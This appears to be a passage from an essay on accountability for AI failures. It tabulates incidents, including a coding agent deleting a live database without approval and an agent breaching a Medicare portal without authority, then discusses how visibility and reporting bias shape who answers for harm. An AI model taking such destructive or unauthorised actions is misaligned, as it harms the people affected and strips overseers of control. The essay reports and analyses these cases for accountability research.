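| PocketOS: a coding agent deleted a live database | PocketOS, which had not approved the deletion | Rental firms, their customers and the founder | Railway delayed deletions of this kind |
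| Amazon: an agent's changes interrupted a cloud service | Amazon's engineers | Customers, and the engineer whom Amazon's explanation implied was at fault | Mandatory peer review, and reportedly senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes |
| Cigna: software selected claims to reject | The company's doctors | Patients and the doctors who treated them, and Cigna in court | California required a qualified professional to decide |
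| UnitedHealth: an algorithm estimated when care should end | The company's medical directors | Patients and their families, and UnitedHealth in court | Federal guidance against relying on an algorithm alone |
| OpenAI: an agent breached a Medicare portal | Nobody had given the agent this authority | The Australian government, and OpenAI's reputation | Australia began planning tighter rules |

The two insurers had the most human sign-off and the weakest protection for the people affected. Cruise had no human in the car, and its managers faced the heaviest consequences. Six cases are too few to show that sign-off makes accountability worse, but two other differences seem more important than whether a human signed. The first is how visible the harm was, since a woman trapped under a car attracts more attention than a letter refusing a claim. The second is whether an outsider could stop the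 company from operating. California could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks, while patients had to appeal against refusals one at a time.

These cases are not a reliable guide to how often AI systems fail or who usually answers for the failures. They are public because someone wanted attention or couldn't avoid it. Andon Labs and Samruk-Kazyna announced their AI managers and directors themselves, but a company that lets an agent decide most of its refunds has no reason to tell anyone. PocketOS is known because its founder posted about it, and most companies that lose data through their own carelessness would rather not publicize it. Reporters learned from internal documents and former employees how Cigna and UnitedHealth handled claims. Collections such as the AI Incident Database don't correct for this bias, because they depend largely on news reports.

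The bias probably makes accountability look stronger than it is. Publicity often forces a company to explain itself, so the cases reporters find are also the ones in which somebody is most likely to have answered for the failure. The bias may also make AI systems look less reliable than they are, because nobody reports a correct acne prescription. To measure either effect, a regulator would have to take a random sample of companies' automated decisions, check how many were wrong, and find out what happened to the people affected.
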